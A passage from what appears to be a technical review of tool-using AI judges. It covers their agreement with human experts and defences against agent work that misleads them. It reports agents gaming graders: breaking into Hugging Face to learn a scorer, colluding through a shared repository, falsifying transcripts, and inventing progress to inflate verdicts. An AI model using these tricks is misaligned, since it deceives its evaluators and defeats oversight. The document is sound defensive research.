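| Searches a recording with tools | 54% | 40% | 32% |
| Takes part in the session | 92% | 70% | 60% |

Search tools did not help the judge decide more criteria, because the recordings often didn't contain the relevant situation. The gap was widest for conflicts, where the participating judge decided every case and the other two decided about a fifth. The agreement figures are somewhat unfair to the judges that used recordings, since "insufficient evidence" counts as wrong even when the recording contains no relevant evidence. The participating judge also missed 40% of the failures, so creating the situation is only a partial solution.

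This method can't grade a run that has already finished. It suits tests of behaviour that ordinary tasks rarely provoke, such as whether an agent asks for permission before it deletes something. The judge has to avoid giving the answer away. If it says "You remember I was upset yesterday, don't you?", it supplies the memory it is trying to test. Ryu and colleagues filter out such probes, along with any in which the judge performs the desired behaviour itself.

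### Ways that tools can mislead a judge

Even when nobody is trying to fool it, a tool-using judge can go wrong in ways that a single-call judge can't.

A judge's checks can change the evidence it is grading. For example, if a judge runs `src/visualize.py` to see whether it works, the script overwrites the agent's images, and any later measurement of them grades the judge's run instead of the agent's. Querying a service can also add the judge's requests to the log of the agent's requests. The safest approach is to save the logs and copy the workspace before any checks, do all the reading first, and run programs only in a second copy. Copying also needs care because a simple copy command may reset the files' modification times. In a separate experiment on desktop tasks, Li, Zhou and colleagues gave their judge read-only access to the agent's virtual machine, which prevents this kind of damage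 but also rules out any check that has to write something.

Web pages can change between the agent's run and the judge's check. Gou and colleagues count 57 tasks that explicitly depend on dates or on changing information such as prices. If a shop raises a price after the agent reports it correctly, a judge that opens the page later will wrongly fail the answer. An incorrect answer can also become correct by the time the judge checks it. Task 51 is also vulnerable because its first requirement refers to a blog post that the author could edit or remove. Saving each page when the agent visits it avoids most of these errors. If that isn't possible, the judge should run soon after the agent and record when it fetched each page.

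The judge may also run out of turns, time or money before it has enough evidence. Ryu and colleagues add a final step that scores the run on whatever evidence the judge has collected. WeaveBench retries a judge that hits a temporary error and eventually marks the case as "judging failed". Counting such cases as ordinary failures would penalise agents whose work takes longer to examine, but leaving them out can also be misleading. If a judge passes 360 of 1,000 runs, fails 540 and doesn't finish 100, the pass rate is 36% with the unfinished runs counted as failures and 40% with them left out, but judging them all could put it anywhere from 36% to 46%. It is better to report the unfinished cases separately, then rerun them with a larger budget or send them to a person. Checking the critical items first also helps, because an early failure can make the other checks unnecessary.

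The most common mistake may be treating a tool's output as proof of more than it shows. A directory listing shows that a file exists, not that its contents are right. A script that finishes without an error may have done nothing. A search for "1080" in the code may find only a comment. Empty results are especially easy to misread, because the judge may have searched the wrong folder or, as with Mind2Web 2's collapsed sections, used a tool that doesn't capture the relevant part of the page. Before treating an empty result as evidence that something is missing, the judge should confirm that the same search can find something known to be there. A developer can test each check in advance on one correct example and one incorrect one.

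### Running the loop on task 51

Suppose an agent has finished task 51 and left a script and three images. Its closing message says that the images are 1080p and hide the word FUTURE. Before the judge starts, a program saves the log, the blog post and the files' original modification times, and makes a copy of the workspace. The judge then checks the five items of the split rubric:

| Item | Evidence fetched | Finding | Verdict |
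|---|---|---|---|
| A. The script follows the blog post | The script and the saved post | Each step in the post has matching code | Pass |
| B. The script produced the images | The log and the original file times | The last run saved these three files, and the times match | Pass |
| C. The images are 1,080 pixels high | The height of every image | All three are 768 pixels high | Fail |
| D. The images hide "FUTURE" | Full-size images and small, blurred copies | The word appears in two of the blurred copies | Undecided |
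| E. The agent opened the images to check | Every tool call after the script saved them | No call opens an image | Fail |

If item B had failed, the judge could have stopped there, because C, D and E all depend on it.

The judge needs another turn to grade item D. It can try other sizes and amounts of blur on the third image, and run the same procedure on a picture known to hide a word. If the procedure finds the word in the known picture but nothing in the third image, that is some evidence for a fail, though a person may still see a word that the model can't. The judge should also look at the full-size images, because a word that is plainly visible there is not hidden.

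The verdict on E depends on what the log records. If the harness logs every tool call and none of them opens an image, that is good evidence that the agent never looked at one. If the agent could have viewed images without leaving a log entry, the verdict should be "undecided".

Whether item D is worth a person's time depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. If every item must pass, the run has already failed on C and E. If the developer gives partial credit, D could still change the score.

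## How well tool-using judges agree with human experts

The claim that a tool-using judge can replace a human evaluator goes back to a 2024 paper by Zhuge and colleagues, who wrote the DevAI tasks. They reported that their judge matched a consensus of experts on about 90% of requirements, compared with about 70% for a single-call judge, and concluded that it was as reliable as their human evaluators. Their data show a large gain from letting a judge open files, but the comparison with people is less convincing. Accuracy was also much lower on a harder benchmark from 2026.

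### How the experts labelled DevAI

DevAI has 55 tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Three experts, who also co-wrote the paper, then used the workspace and the trajectory to decide whether each agent had met each requirement.

In the first round, the experts worked separately with few instructions and spent 58 hours in total. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, partly because they handled unclear cases differently. One expert failed code that replaced the real data with simple synthetic data. Another assumed, when judging a requirement, that any missing earlier part existed in a minimal form. The third read the requirements literally and didn't run any code. The experts then spent another 28.5 working hours discussing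 their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which became the gold label.

By this consensus, MetaGPT met 22% of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 45% and OpenHands 43%. Only two of the 165 runs met every requirement.

### What each part of the judge added

Zhuge and colleagues designed eight modules for their judge and added them one at a time, measuring agreement with the consensus on OpenHands' work:

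| Module added | What it does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether the requirement is met | 65.0% |
| Graph | Maps the project's files and their dependencies | 76.0% |
| Read | Opens files, including images and documents | 82.2% |
| Locate | Finds the files that the requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Search | Looks for relevant pieces of code | 86.1% |
| Retrieve (search removed) | Extracts relevant steps from the trajectory | 90.2% |
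| Planning | Chooses the judge's next actions | 88.5% |
| Memory | Supplies the judge's earlier verdicts | 88.0% |

Agreement rose from 65.0% with the ask module alone to 90.4% once the judge could also find and read the right files. Always answering "no" would have scored 57.1%, only slightly worse than the ask module alone. DevAI makes files easy to find because its requirements often name them. In task 51, for example, every requirement gives a file or folder. The locate module would probably help less if the agent could save its work anywhere.

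The researchers attribute planning's lower agreement to unstable plans that produced inconsistent evidence, and memory's to one wrong verdict influencing the next. They also suspect that after passing one requirement, the judge became too willing to pass those that depended on it. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the losses were small. The planning version agreed on six fewer requirements, and the memory version on eight fewer, than the version with 90.2% agreement.

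Search did more harm, but the workspaces were usually small enough for a model to read in full. Zhuge and colleagues expect search to be more useful on larger projects.

The final judge gathered its own evidence using the graph, locate, read, retrieve and ask modules, but in a largely prescribed way. The study supports giving a judge access to the right files, but it provides little evidence on whether a judge should plan its own investigation.

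### Comparing the judge with the experts

The table below shows agreement with the consensus on all requirements. The "always no" row shows what a judge would score by failing everything.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Single-call judge, without trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Single-call judge, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
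| Tool-using judge, without trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Tool-using judge, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Expert furthest from the consensus | 83.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Middle expert | 92.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Expert closest to the consensus | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The text of the paper gives the tool-using judge 92.07% on OpenHands, but in the results table that figure belongs to MetaGPT.

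The tool-using judge did about as well as a typical expert from this group, but not as well as the three experts' majority vote, which it never beat. Averaged over the three agents, the version with the trajectory scored 89.6%, and the middle expert scored 89.5%. The judge beat the closest expert only on OpenHands, by one or two requirements, which could easily be chance.

Even this comparison is slightly unfair. It favours the experts because they helped form the consensus, so their own first verdicts influenced the labels used to score them. An expert who argued persuasively would also end up closer to the consensus, whether or not the argument was correct. The judge had an advantage too, because the researchers chose its modules using the labels for OpenHands, the only agent on which it beat every expert. A fairer test would use new tasks and compare the judge with an expert who took no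 part in setting the gold labels.

### False passes and false fails on DevAI

Raw agreement makes the single-call judge look better than it was, because it failed most requirements. The paper doesn't report balanced accuracy, but the published figures are enough to estimate it. The experts passed 157 of OpenHands' requirements, while the single-call judge without the trajectory passed 42, a difference of 115. The two disagreed on 145 requirements. The numbers of false fails and false passes must therefore satisfy

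false fails − false passes = 115

false fails + false passes = 145

This gives 130 false fails and 15 false passes. The judge recognised only 17% of the satisfied requirements and 93% of the unsatisfied ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call, without trajectory | 75% | 62% | 55% |
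| Single-call, with trajectory | 60% | 71% | 70% |
| Tool-using, without trajectory | 86% | 85% | 90% |
| Tool-using, with trajectory | 90% | 87% | 90% |

These estimates are approximate because the published percentages fit a total of 366 requirements, not 365, and the GPT-Pilot counts are inconsistent by one requirement. But the tool-using judge's balanced accuracy is 11 to 35 percentage points higher than the other judge's, and these errors are far too small to explain that gap.

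The judge was less reliable on whole tasks. When given the trajectory, it counted three tasks as completed by GPT-Pilot and two by OpenHands, while the experts counted one for each. At least three of its five passes were therefore false, although the numbers are tiny.

An accurate average can also hide wrong verdicts. Without access to the trajectory, the tool-using judge estimated that OpenHands had met 42.6% of its requirements, compared with the experts' 42.9%. It still wrongly failed about 18 requirements and wrongly passed about 17, and these errors nearly cancelled out. The judge is good enough for estimating OpenHands' overall score, but anyone using its individual verdicts would have about 35 errors.

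### What the DevAI evaluation cost

The experts spent 86.5 hours on the evaluation, which Zhuge and colleagues valued at $15 an hour, or $1,297.50. The tool-using judge cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes, which is 2.36% of the human cost and 2.28% of the human time. The paper's cost section swaps these two percentages.

The real saving in money could be larger, because $15 an hour is very little for an AI expert. But the human figure also includes the time of three people and their discussions. The fastest expert spent 16.5 hours on the first round, which would cost $247.50 at the same rate, and the judge cost about 12% of that.

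The single-call judge cost $29.63, nearly as much as the tool-using judge, because it did not select the relevant context. It took only 11 minutes, so in this comparison the main drawback of the more accurate tool-using judge was that it was much slower.

### The same models with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* tests whether these gains hold on other kinds of work. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from search agents, agents that edit files or databases, and agents that use PowerPoint, Word and Excel. For the file, database and office tasks, a program replays the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge can inspect. For search tasks, the judge can browse the web.

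People assigned the gold labels for most of the search answers, and a vote of six language models decided the rest. For the other tasks, the researchers took verdicts from test scripts and checked them by hand. The benchmark therefore mostly, but not entirely, measures agreement with human judgement.

The main experiment gave two models tools and compared them with the same models reading only the trajectory. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three runs. The "always yes" column is an estimate from the published error rates.

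| Work | Trajectories | Always "yes" | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 64 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 156 | 80 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 62 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 64 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 67 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
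| Word | 24 | 67 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 38 | 67 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 516 | 67 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models. The gain was largest on PowerPoint (31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek) and smallest on databases (2 and 6 points). This may be because a judge without tools can learn much of what changed in a database from the log of commands, but little about how a slide looks from a log of clicks.

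The average weights each row equally, so the 24 Word trajectories count as much as the 156 deep search trajectories. Weighting the rows by their number of trajectories would reduce GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and leave DeepSeek's at about 14. Results for the small groups are also noisy. DeepSeek's 95% interval for PowerPoint with tools runs from 67 to 99, and that interval reflects only the variation between three runs on the same trajectories.

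Without tools, both models had lower F1 scores than a judge that always answers "yes", though F1 tends to overrate such a judge. With tools, balanced accuracy, calculated from the published error rates and averaged over the seven groups, rises from 61% to 73% for GPT-5-mini and from 65% to 75% for DeepSeek. Tools therefore made both judges more accurate, but left them well below the roughly 90% on DevAI.

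Much of DeepSeek's improvement came from accepting more correct work. On file tasks, tools cut its false-fail rate from 30% to 9%, but its false-pass rate stayed at 49%. On database tasks, it still passed 57% of faulty runs, down from 70%. On deep search, its false-pass rate rose from 21% to 36%. A developer mainly concerned about false passes would miss this by looking only at the F1 scores.

The researchers state that their tool-using judges consistently beat the strongest single-call judges. But Gemini 3 Pro without tools averaged 75.1, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and second only to DeepSeek with tools. A stronger model can therefore be an alternative to adding tools, though the two can also be combined. In a smaller test of four other models on three kinds of task, tools improved 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where tools lowered its score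 from 69.8 to 62.7.

### More turns and more reasoning

Allowing DeepSeek more turns raised its score on every kind of task the researchers tested, and most of the gain came from the first increases. The score rose most on Word and PowerPoint tasks, probably because the judge had to inspect several parts of a document.

More reasoning did not help as reliably. GPT-5-mini averaged 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it. These differences could be noise, but they don't justify paying for the highest setting by default.

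The program surrounding the model also affects scores. With ReAct, a method that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on wide search, compared with 60.8 without any tools. But DeepSeek's PowerPoint score rose from 83.1 to 95.2 with the same method.

Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors occurred after it had found relevant information. In every group, at least 78% of its errors came from misreading tool results or reasoning badly from correct evidence. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder but left one copy of each behind. DeepSeek found all seven pairs and noticed that the task could require moving both copies, but still called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and passed the agent.

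In another case, the judge correctly concluded in its reasoning that a required file didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The cause may have been a budget limit or the program that extracted the verdict. Developers should check the recorded verdicts as well as the judge's explanations, because the two can differ.

### A judge that receives selected evidence

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports lower agreement, but its judge does not appear to use tools. The benchmark tests coding agents with simulated users who add requirements during the session, such as a student who asks for an explanation of a bug fix. A program selects the evidence for each requirement, usually the agent's visible messages, and either applies a fixed check or gives the evidence to a judge model. In one group of tasks, the evidence can also include file changes and execution records.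 The paper describes no step in which the judge fetches anything itself, so this setup is closer to a single-call judge.

Two software engineers reviewed 148 verdicts, 126 from checks during a session and 22 from final checks. They labelled each requirement as satisfied, unmet or unresolved, and settled their disagreements. After correcting for how they had sampled the cases, the researchers found 71.0% agreement between the verdicts and the engineers' labels, with a kappa of 0.473. Part of the disagreement was over the "unresolved" label. When the verdicts were reduced to accept or reject, agreement rose to 77.2%.

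The engineers agreed with 89.2% of the automated checks' passes, but the checks passed only 74.5% of the requirements that the engineers considered satisfied. Together with the accept-or-reject agreement, these figures imply that the checks had a balanced accuracy of about 79% and wrongly passed about 18% of unsatisfied requirements.

The choice of evidence can change a judge's verdict. During one coding session, a judge decided that the agent had met three of the user's requirements, but at the end a judge with different evidence marked all three as unmet. Wang and colleagues don't assume the later verdict is correct.

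It is also unclear how independently the engineers produced the human labels. The paper describes its review as "AI-assisted" and elsewhere lists human validation of the judge as future work.

### Why the results differ

Another 2026 paper, *Interactive Reward Agent*, reports a result closer to the DevAI one. Its judge checks the state of graphical applications after an agent has used them. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 94 of 100 tasks (kappa 0.84), whereas a judge that failed every run would have agreed on 71. It correctly rejected all 71 failures but wrongly failed 6 of the 29 successful runs, giving a balanced accuracy of 90%.

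| Work judged | Where the judge's evidence comes from | Source of gold labels | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI requirements | Files and trajectory, gathered by the judge | Consensus of three authors | 87–90% |
| Graphical applications | Application state, gathered by the judge | Human reviewers | 90% |
| Search, data and office tasks | Web and restored environments, searched by the judge | People, checked scripts and model votes | 73–75% |
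| Users' added coding requirements | Evidence selected by a program | Two software engineers | 79% |

This table can't be used to rank the judges because the cases differ in difficulty. DevAI's agents often failed in obvious ways. MetaGPT, for example, saved an average of only 0.42 code files per task, so the judge could often mark a requirement as unmet because the named file didn't exist. For each file or database task, *AJ-Bench* includes up to three successful and three failed attempts, and a failed attempt may contain a plausible result with one mistake.

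The gold labels also differ. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which also tests a judge that interacts with graphical applications, two researchers rechecked runs that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 in common. If a judge correctly passes one of these runs, the script's uncorrected label makes it count as a false pass. The hand-checking in *AJ-Bench* should remove many errors of this kind.

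A failure label can also cover several problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates real agent failures from faulty checks, broken tasks and cases that nobody can settle from the available evidence. Two models labelled 150 trajectories this way and disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74 of them, and people then reviewed those 74. If a benchmark marks every such case as pass or fail, some of a judge's apparent errors may be problems with the task.

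*Hippo* excluded six of its 200 audited runs because people had disagreed or couldn't decide, and reported 94.3% agreement on the other 194. Counting all six as errors would lower this slightly, to 91.5%. The 99% reported for Mind2Web 2 came after a review of only the disputed verdicts.

Agreement also depends on what the judge is asked to assess and whether partial success counts. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, judges agreed with people less often about how an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded. *CUA-Universe* found that five of 480 runs accepted by its judge were only partly successful. These are false passes only if the standard is complete success.

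Developers choosing a judge can learn more from how much tools improve the same model's agreement with human experts than from an overall agreement rate on another benchmark. They can measure this improvement by having the model grade each of their own labelled runs with and without tools, using the same rubric.

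## Protecting a tool-using judge from the work it examines

The tools that let a judge check an agent's work also expose the judge to anything harmful in that work. If a judge only reads a fixed text, the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict. A tool-using judge opens files the agent made, sometimes runs code the agent left, and has its own permissions, such as access to a database or a paid account. If it reruns the script from task 51 on an ordinary machine, any harmful code in the script runs with the judge's permissions and can do damage beyond the case being graded.

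### Deliberate, learned and accidental influence

Some agents try to defeat the system that grades them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Their main motive seemed to be learning how their scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

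An agent with no plan to deceive can also learn a misleading habit because a judge rewarded that habit in training. It can mislead a judge by accident too, for example by writing a confident progress note before finishing the task. In one *AJ-Bench* case, an agent that had to fix a bug made an unrelated change to the file. The change distracted the judge, which couldn't find the real bug by itself.

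The judge may see the same text in all three cases, but the defences differ. Accidental notes don't adapt to new safeguards. A habit that the agent learned from one judge's rewards may work less well on a different judge. A deliberate attempt can use anything the agent knows about the grading, so the developer should assume the agent has read the judge's code and prompts.

### Where the judge is exposed

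| Channel | What could go wrong | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory text | A false claim of progress sways the verdict | Give credit only for what tool outputs or files confirm |
| Workspace files | A note steers the judge, or a falsified file passes as evidence | Read a frozen copy, and compare files with records the agent couldn't edit |
| Fetched pages | A page contains misleading text, or the judge's request sends private data out | Use saved pages, with no network access by default |
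| Rerun scripts and tests | The agent's code reports a false result or damages the judge's machine | Run the code in a disposable copy and decide the verdict elsewhere |
| Shared state and credentials | The judge changes something outside the case, or one run leaves material for another | Give each case its own read-only access and no shared accounts |
| Memory between cases | A false conclusion from one case affects later verdicts | Start each case with an empty memory |

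A file can do damage even if nobody runs it. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Grades the Agent?* that one of their graders reserved memory based on a number in the agent's output, which could have used up the host machine's memory, so they gave every grader a memory limit.

Shared services can undo isolation that looks complete. The agents in the July incident were supposed to work separately, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through a shared package repository. Judges that share a cache or a storage account could leak information between cases in the same way.

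Removing a judge's memory probably costs little accuracy, since the memory module didn't help on DevAI.

### How far text can move a verdict

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how an agent's stated reasoning affects nine judges. A model rewrote the reasoning in 800 web-agent runs, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Inventing progress raised the false-pass rate more than adopting a more confident or careful style did. Invented progress raised the rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, and by about 7.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The published increases imply that GPT-4o's rate rose from about 29% to 56%. All the judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the reference labels came from GPT-5.

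The effect also appeared with live agents. On 50 tasks, one agent was told to report problems plainly, and another was told to sound confident and play problems down. Their real success rates were nearly identical, but two judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 points.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase in false passes from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Repeated voting helped less. Increasing the number of GPT-4o votes from 4 to 32 still left the false-pass rate well above the original. Removing the reasoning prevents it from misleading the judge, but this lowered recall by as much as 13 points, because judges sometimes need the reasoning to understand an action. The researchers suspect that these measures mostly make a judge stricter, without making it better at telling real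 progress from invented progress.

Those judges had no tools. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested four judges that could query databases, read files and run code. The researchers added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and contradicting the verdict the judge had reached without the note. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. It overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a hedged remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the run overturned about 10%. Some verdicts would have changed anyway if the judge had graded the same run again, so the note may not have caused every reversal.

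Investigating more didn't reliably protect the judges. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge gathered the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. These judges also reversed more often on cases where they took more turns, though this may only mean that harder cases take longer.

The researchers tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

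| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Short guide based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The researchers emphasise that the remedies also remove helpful corrections, but a reasonably accurate judge has many more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a judge starts with 800 correct verdicts out of 1,000, the notes would overturn 144 correct verdicts and fix 60 wrong ones without a remedy. With the simple instruction, those numbers fall to 40 and 24, which reduces the net loss from 84 to 16. At these rates, the instruction is worthwhile for any judge that is right more than 58% of the time. The benefit may be smaller in practice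 because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note to expect.

The note had about half as much effect inside the trajectory as in the judge's own instructions, so developers should be especially careful about what they add to the prompt themselves. For example, if a cheap judge escalates a case to a stronger one, the stronger judge's prompt shouldn't include the first verdict.

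*MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, prompts its judge to treat all logs, files and tool outputs as evidence and never as instructions. A program then checks that the judge received every source it cites. This catches invented citations, but a real citation to a false statement would still pass.

Measuring what the agent did is safer than asking the judge to discount the agent's claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that may claim to have read every file in a review. A program records which files' contents reached the agent, so a confident tone in the agent's report can't change the list of unread files. The judge compares the report with that record and doesn't see the transcript or the workspace.

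### Separating the work, the tests and the verdict

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a system that keeps the agent's code away from the verdict. It works like this:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, a program copies the changed files from the folders meant to hold its work.
2. For each test case that runs code, the system puts these files into a fresh copy of the original environment, which has no network access and no expected answers.
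3. A small program runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the results without judging them.
4. A trusted program outside that environment checks the size and format of the results, compares them with the expected answers and decides the verdict.
5. The system destroys the test environment before the next case.

Even if the agent's code takes over the environment in step 2, it can't simply report a pass. It has to return the right values without access to the answers. Separate environments also stop one test from altering a file that the next one checks, which was possible in one of the original benchmark tasks.

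AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this system, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The new and original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the added protection changed few verdicts on ordinary work. Most of the 22 tasks that couldn't be converted either had a speed target or needed something that can't be saved as files, such as a running service.

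Houlamy and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. In the harder test, the model could read the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attempts, of which SplitBench rejected 126 (75%). The 42 successful attempts had these causes:

| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too loose | 33 |
| The answers were already public | 5 |
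| The code produced the expected output without the required feature | 3 |
| A comment in the converted grading code gave away the answer | 1 |

None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. But the researchers had told the model not to break out of its container or attack the host machine, because without that instruction its safeguards stopped it. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the container and host would withstand such attacks.

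The original graders accepted 230 of 429 planted attempts to tamper with the grading, while SplitBench accepted none. This comparison favours SplitBench, because the researchers admitted a converted task only if it rejected all its planted attempts.

SplitBench's grader is ordinary code, so persuasive text has no effect on it. A language-model judge could be misled by text in the results, so it should receive as little free text as possible. On task 51, a trusted program can read the image sizes from the copied files without running anything from the agent. To check whether the script works, the judge can run it in a disposable environment and have the trusted program measure the new images. The judge then receives a few numbers instead of whatever the script prints. The hidden text is harder to handle safely because the judge has to look at the images, which are supposed to contain words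 on this task.

### What isolation leaves open

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined which defences would have stopped exploits in recorded runs. It used 456 trajectories selected from more than 31,000 public ones and labelled by human reviewers. Of these, 69% contained at least one exploit of the scoring, but the set includes deliberately elicited exploits, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use. The paper considered six standard isolation mechanisms, one at a time. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of the paper's seven categories. None of the mechanisms helped with systems that treat an error as a pass, or with success criteria that don't capture the task.

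In two of their examples, an isolated grader still gave full marks to work that didn't meet the task's requirements. A submitted proof included a setting that turned off part of the proof checker. In a data-matching task, the agent found the hidden answers online and submitted them in the required format. Another agent solved the same data task honestly and received the same score. The grader couldn't distinguish the two runs from the submitted files alone, so it would also have needed a record of how each agent obtained its answer.

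That record has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. METR found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident. A developer can avoid relying on such transcripts by recording tool calls and service requests outside the agent's environment, as Ye and colleagues do in Claw-Eval.

Zheng and colleagues report identifying exploits with 96% accuracy using records from the host system, compared with 36% for a detector that used only transcripts. The gap probably overstates the value of the extra records. If the test had the same mix of runs as the full set, always reporting an exploit would have scored 69%, so the transcript detector was a weak baseline.

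The developer also has to decide what happens when a check fails to run. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, a failed isolation check voids the run without lowering the agent's score. *WeClawArena* (2026), which tests agents working for different users, excludes runs with missing logs from its results. This is fair if the evaluation system lost the logs, but an agent that could delete them could remove its own failures from the average. SplitBench has a safer rule that counts an error inside an environment the agent's code controls as a failure and an infrastructure error as an invalid attempt, so neither counts as a pass.

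The judge's powers need limits too. In *WeClawArena*, the judge reads a fixed packet of evidence and can't change the scores that ordinary code has calculated. This limits the damage if something misleads the judge, but it also prevents it from fetching more evidence. A compromise would be to have one process gather and save evidence, with no power over the score, and another set the score from the saved evidence.

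### Which defences have evidence behind them

| Defence | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh isolated process for each case | SplitBench tests fresh environments as part of a larger design. For a model judge, as in WeaveBench, the benefit is mainly reasoned | Start-up time |
| Restored snapshot | Tested within SplitBench | Loses running services and some file permissions |
| Read-only access | Reasoned | Rules out checks that need to write something |
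| No network by default | Tested within SplitBench, but not separately for model judges | The judge can't verify live information |
| Logs outside the agent's reach | Tested against a weak transcript-only baseline | Extra recording and storage |
| Checks written before the run | Mostly reasoned. Claw-Eval's fixed checks found violations that a model missed, but those checks also set the standard | Misses problems that nobody foresaw |
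| Planted cases with known answers | Used to test SplitBench's graders | Someone has to write and update them |

SplitBench combines several defences, so its results don't show how much each one contributes. Zheng and colleagues assess each defence separately, but only by estimating what it would have prevented in past runs. Neither study tests the whole arrangement with a language model deciding the verdict.

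A developer with little time should begin with a disposable copy, a judge without credentials or network access, and external logs. These measures limit the damage even if something in a file leads the judge to return the wrong verdict. If a task needs the web, the developer can allow particular sites, but the judge can still reach everything those sites offer.

### Panels and rubrics when every judge reads the same file

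A panel can help if its members respond differently to a misleading statement. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that committees of different models lowered the success rate of manipulation by 20 to 47 percentage points compared with single judges. The study covered five models and four evaluation tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about agent trajectories.

A majority vote would help much less if the statement affects each judge strongly. Suppose it leads each of three judges to pass a bad run 35% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority passes the run 28% of the time. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.391 and the same model of correlated errors as before, this rises to 33%. Letting any judge veto a pass would reduce the 33% to 15%, but would also produce more false fails.

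In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026), seven judges compared pairs of answers about images after reading a false statement attributed to another judge. On the larger dataset, the statement overturned 35.4% of their correct verdicts. Labelling the statement as the judge's own instead of another judge's made almost no difference.

Shu then compared each statement with votes that the other judges had cast before seeing it. If the statement contradicted the majority vote, the system discarded it and kept the judge's original verdict. This blocked 84.9% of the false statements and cut the net accuracy loss from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. It also wrongly discarded 4.9% of the correct statements from real panel members.

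The method works because the earlier votes are independent of the false statement. It does not help when every judge reads the same false evidence from the start, such as a log of task 51 that the agent has changed to report 1080p images, because the panel's votes then provide no more independent evidence than a single vote.

A rubric doesn't fix this either, though it can direct a judge away from the agent's general claims. In *Gaming the Judge*, a rubric made some judges more resistant to invented progress, but less consistently than a direct warning did. The evidence that each item requires matters more. The falsified run will pass an item that checks whether the log reports the right size, but it will fail one that checks the dimensions of the saved files, provided that a trusted program measures them. If the files could also be false, the judge needs a record from outside the agent's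 environment.

### Testing the defences with planted cases

Houlamy and colleagues tested every converted grader with four kinds of planted case. The reference solution had to pass, and an untouched environment had to fail. Plausible wrong solutions had to get the same verdict from the old and new graders, and attempts to tamper with the grading had to fail. The later attack campaign still found two conversion errors that the AI reviewers had missed, including the comment that gave away an answer. Planted cases therefore need to include tampering attempts by someone who didn't build the judge.

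KC's method of damaging good trajectories supplies more test cases for a language-model judge. A developer can also have the judge grade the same failed run with and without a confident progress note. On task 51, the images would be 768 pixels high in both versions, so the judge should fail both. If it passes only the version with the note, the note has changed the verdict.

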